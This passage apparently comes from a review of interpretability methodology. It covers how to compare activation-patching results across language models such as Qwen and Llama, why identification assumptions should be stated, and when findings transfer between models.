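1. **Choose shared items.** Fix the list of candidates before running any model, and keep the items that every model answers correctly. With five models that are each right on 60% of items, as few as 8% would survive if their errors were independent. Since this favours easy items, also report each model's results on its own surviving set.
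2. **Match the unpatched behaviour.** Report each model's clean and counterfactual logit differences, and check whether the result holds on items where these are similar.
3. **Give each model the same tuning budget.** Choose the settings on one set of items and report the results on another. Searching 64 settings at every layer means 1,024 attempts in a 16-layer model and 3,072 in a 48-layer model, so it is fairer to search the same number of evenly spaced layers.
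4. **Compare the models item by item.** If $A_i$ and $M_i$ are the normalised effects of restoring attention and MLPs on item $i$, the contrast between Qwen and Llama is

$$D_i = (A_i^{\text{Qwen}} - M_i^{\text{Qwen}}) - (A_i^{\text{Llama}} - M_i^{\text{Llama}})$$

For example, effects of 0.5 and 0.3 in Qwen and 0.2 and 0.6 in Llama give $D_i$ = 0.6. Resampling the items gives an interval for the average $D_i$ that applies to other facts in these two models, but not to other models with the same design.

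To attribute a difference to one feature, researchers need models that differ only in that feature. The most direct approach is to train them, as DepthBench did for residual stream designs. Another is to alter an existing model, as Baroni and colleagues did when they removed LayerNorm and gave a comparison model the same extra training.

Comparing saved checkpoints from a single training run takes less compute. Da Silva and colleagues suspected that a second stage of pretraining causes the right answer to emerge only in late layers, which would explain why DoLa fails in many models. They compared OLMo checkpoints from the ends of the first and second stages and found no significant difference. The late emergence was already present after 100 billion tokens, early in the first stage. This counts against the explanation for OLMo but doesn't rule it out for other models.

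Comparing even matched models requires several training runs of each, because runs of the same design can differ, as they did for Quirke's small model. With only one run per architecture, such a difference could easily be mistaken for an architectural effect. A difference between designs can be attributed to architecture only if it is larger than the difference between runs of the same design.

To find the cause of the contrast between Qwen and Llama, one could train small models with each family's tokeniser and each family's block design, in all four combinations, on the same data and with several runs of each. If early attention mattered more whenever the model used Qwen's tokeniser, the tokeniser would be the cause. If the contrast did not appear in any combination, the training data would be the most likely cause. However, the contrast may appear only in larger models.

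### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability papers should state what must be true for their causal claims to follow from their experiments. Econometrics calls these identification assumptions. For activation patching, Lin and Liu list three:

- The components studied account for all the causal pathways.
- Patching does not activate pathways that are normally dormant.
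- The metric measures the behaviour that the claim is about.

They ask authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions in a numbered section, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion changes if an assumption fails.

The claim that Qwen recalls facts mainly through early attention shows why it would help to write down assumptions. The claim depends on the assumptions that noise damages the models in comparable ways, that the facts are comparable, and that restored attention does not work through the MLPs. Writing down the last assumption suggests a way to test it, and the severing results already give a reason to doubt it.

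Lin and Liu's evidence that researchers neglect these assumptions is weaker than their argument. They report that none of 30 papers had a dedicated section on the assumptions, but their coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details such as venue and year, so they could not have seen such a section. The two coders also agreed poorly on how far papers disclosed their assumptions (kappa was 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). In a smaller audit, one coder searched the main text of ten papers and also found no dedicated section, but the sample was hand-picked and there was no second coder.

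One objection is that interpretability is engineering, so a method only has to work. Lin and Liu reply that their rule applies only to papers that use causal language, and that other papers can describe what they observed. A second objection is that the field is too young for formal rules. They answer that they don't prescribe a formal framework and only ask authors to state the assumptions their interventions already rely on. A third objection, that authors would paste in standard text, seems harder to answer. Lin and Liu want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions and tests from empty checklists, but reviewers need time and knowledge to do that. Requiring authors to test at least one assumption is probably the best protection, because they can't get a test result by copying standard text.

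### When a finding carries over to another model

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend a related tool from causal inference called transportability, the study of when a causal effect measured in one setting also holds in another. For example, a steering vector that makes GPT-4 more honest on certain prompts may not work on other prompts or in other models. They argue that researchers should state exactly which quantity they are estimating and under what conditions it should carry over.

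Suppose an effect depends only on how well known a fact is. A researcher can measure the effect separately for well-known and obscure facts, then reweight the results with the formula for $\bar{E}$ above to predict the average for a new mix of prompts in the same model. The prediction fails if some other property of the prompts also matters, so the researcher can check for such properties.

Extending a result to another model is harder. Reweighting assumes that $E(z)$ is the same in both settings, but a comparison between models is meant to test whether they respond alike. The intervention may also have no counterpart in the second model. Head 3 in layer 5 of Llama has no special relationship to head 3 in layer 5 of Qwen, because the two models were trained separately. The claim therefore has to refer to a role, such as "the heads that copy the indirect object", and the researcher needs a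 way to find those heads in the new model without relying on the result being tested.

Joshi and colleagues also discuss a pragmatic objection from Nanda and others, who propose judging methods by their success on well-chosen practical tasks. On this view, the way to find out whether a function vector works in Mistral is to try it. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task is informative about another only if it rules out explanations of that success that would not hold for the second task.

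The results from 36 models support both sides. Researchers found them by trying the methods, and no theory had predicted which models would fail. But success in a few models was also a poor predictor of success in the rest. Running the experiment on the model of interest gives better evidence than arguing that the result should transfer. The argument matters when researchers can't run the experiment, for example because the model's weights are not public or the model has not been trained yet.
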